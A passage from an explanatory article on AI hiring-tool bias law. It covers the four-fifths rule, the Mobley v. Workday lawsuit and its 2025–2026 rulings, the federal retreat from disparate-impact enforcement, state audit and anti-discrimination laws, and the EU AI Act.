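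The result also depends on the cutoff. With the slight penalty on women's scores in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 0.92 when half the men pass to 0.76 when 1 per cent do, so an employer could fail the check just by becoming more selective. Because the check compares pass rates, it can also miss a large gap in rejection rates when a tool rejects few people. If 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

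An American employer can't fix a low ratio by using a lower cutoff for women, because the 1991 law forbids adjusting scores or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. The separate thresholds that researchers proposed for COMPAS would be illegal in a hiring test. Changing the label, dropping an unnecessary requirement or choosing a less biased model is legally safer, because everyone still faces the same rule.

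### Fifteen thousand applicants

Mobley's 100 rejections don't prove that the software was biased. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, the chance of 100 applications all being rejected would be roughly 1 in 2,700. But for an applicant with a 2 per cent chance of an offer each time, it would be 13 per cent. A court needs to compare how the tools treated different groups, which takes data on many applicants.

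In May 2025 Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a "collective", a group whose members choose to take part. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job advert and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin reasoned that everyone in the group shared the question of whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people, even if employers used the results differently. If many employers use the same biased model, it may put the same people at a disadvantage with all of them.

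Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law as Workday does, so Bussing seems too dismissive in calling Workday's arguments "sketchy" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the age claim.

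In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants living elsewhere could sue under the state's law. Lin let another plaintiff argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as employment gaps for medical leave. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it.

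### Evidence that the applicants can't see

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that lawyer–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results in their work. The ruling may encourage companies to test their products, since the results won't necessarily be used against them in court. But it can also keep the people a tool scores from finding out how it treats different groups, even when the company knows.

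Strydom reports that the court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and Workday isn't free to access it. A vendor can therefore serve thousands of employers without any one party having all the data needed to test for bias.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination into class actions. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, because each employer chooses which features to turn on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both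 filings.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that a rejection must have come from the AI. But people who join such a lawsuit have usually had many rejections, so their stories would sound similar even if the software made rejection more likely. A more informative test would compare the share of older applicants who got interviews before and after an employer turned the feature on.

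Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, that would not settle whether the tools are biased, but each member would have to sue alone, and few could afford the statistical evidence.

### The federal retreat

The federal government no longer supports disparate-impact claims like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to eliminate such liability as far as possible. That September the EEOC told staff to close its remaining disparate-impact cases, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

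Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it punishes employers who applied the same rule to everyone. Groups may differ in education or experience for reasons that an employer didn't cause. An employer afraid of a lawsuit may also hire by race to keep its hiring rates even across groups, which is itself discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that this pressure to hire by race might put disparate-impact law in conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

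Supporters reply that a disparity alone isn't illegal, since employers can justify practices that the job requires. The rule removes barriers that serve no purpose, such as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, and can expose prejudice that nobody could prove directly.

For software, the supporters have the better argument, though the worry about quotas is reasonable, especially when employers treat the four-fifths rule as a target. A model can learn to reject people for attending a women's college without anyone intending it, and a law that banned only intentional discrimination would leave those people with no claim. Asking an employer to show that its model predicts something the job requires would also expose models that work badly for everyone.

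An executive order or a memo can't repeal a law passed by Congress, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that could investigate employers and pay for experts. That loss matters more with software than with a written job requirement, because rejected applicants often don't know that a model scored them.

### What states and the EU require

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction:

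- **New York City** has since July 2023 required employers to get an independent bias audit each year before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish the results. The audit reports the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.
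- **California** has since October 2025 explicitly applied its employment discrimination rules to automated systems, and requires employers to keep the related records for four years.
- **Illinois** has since January 2026 banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring.
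- **Connecticut** has since October 2026 barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.
- **Colorado** passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but delayed it and then replaced it with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027.

New York requires employers to publish figures on bias, but an employer with a poor ratio can keep using the software. Illinois bans the discriminatory effect, though someone still has to detect it before the ban can be enforced. Some of these rules may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

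In the European Union, employers can already be liable for indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and also requires no intent. Data protection law there limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, as a job rejection can.

The AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of hiring tools, which it classes as high-risk. Makers will have to check their training data for bias, document how a system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using the system and assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

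Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, and the European Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. When Dastin wrote about Amazon in 2018, the American company HireVue was analysing candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews for employers including Unilever and Hilton.
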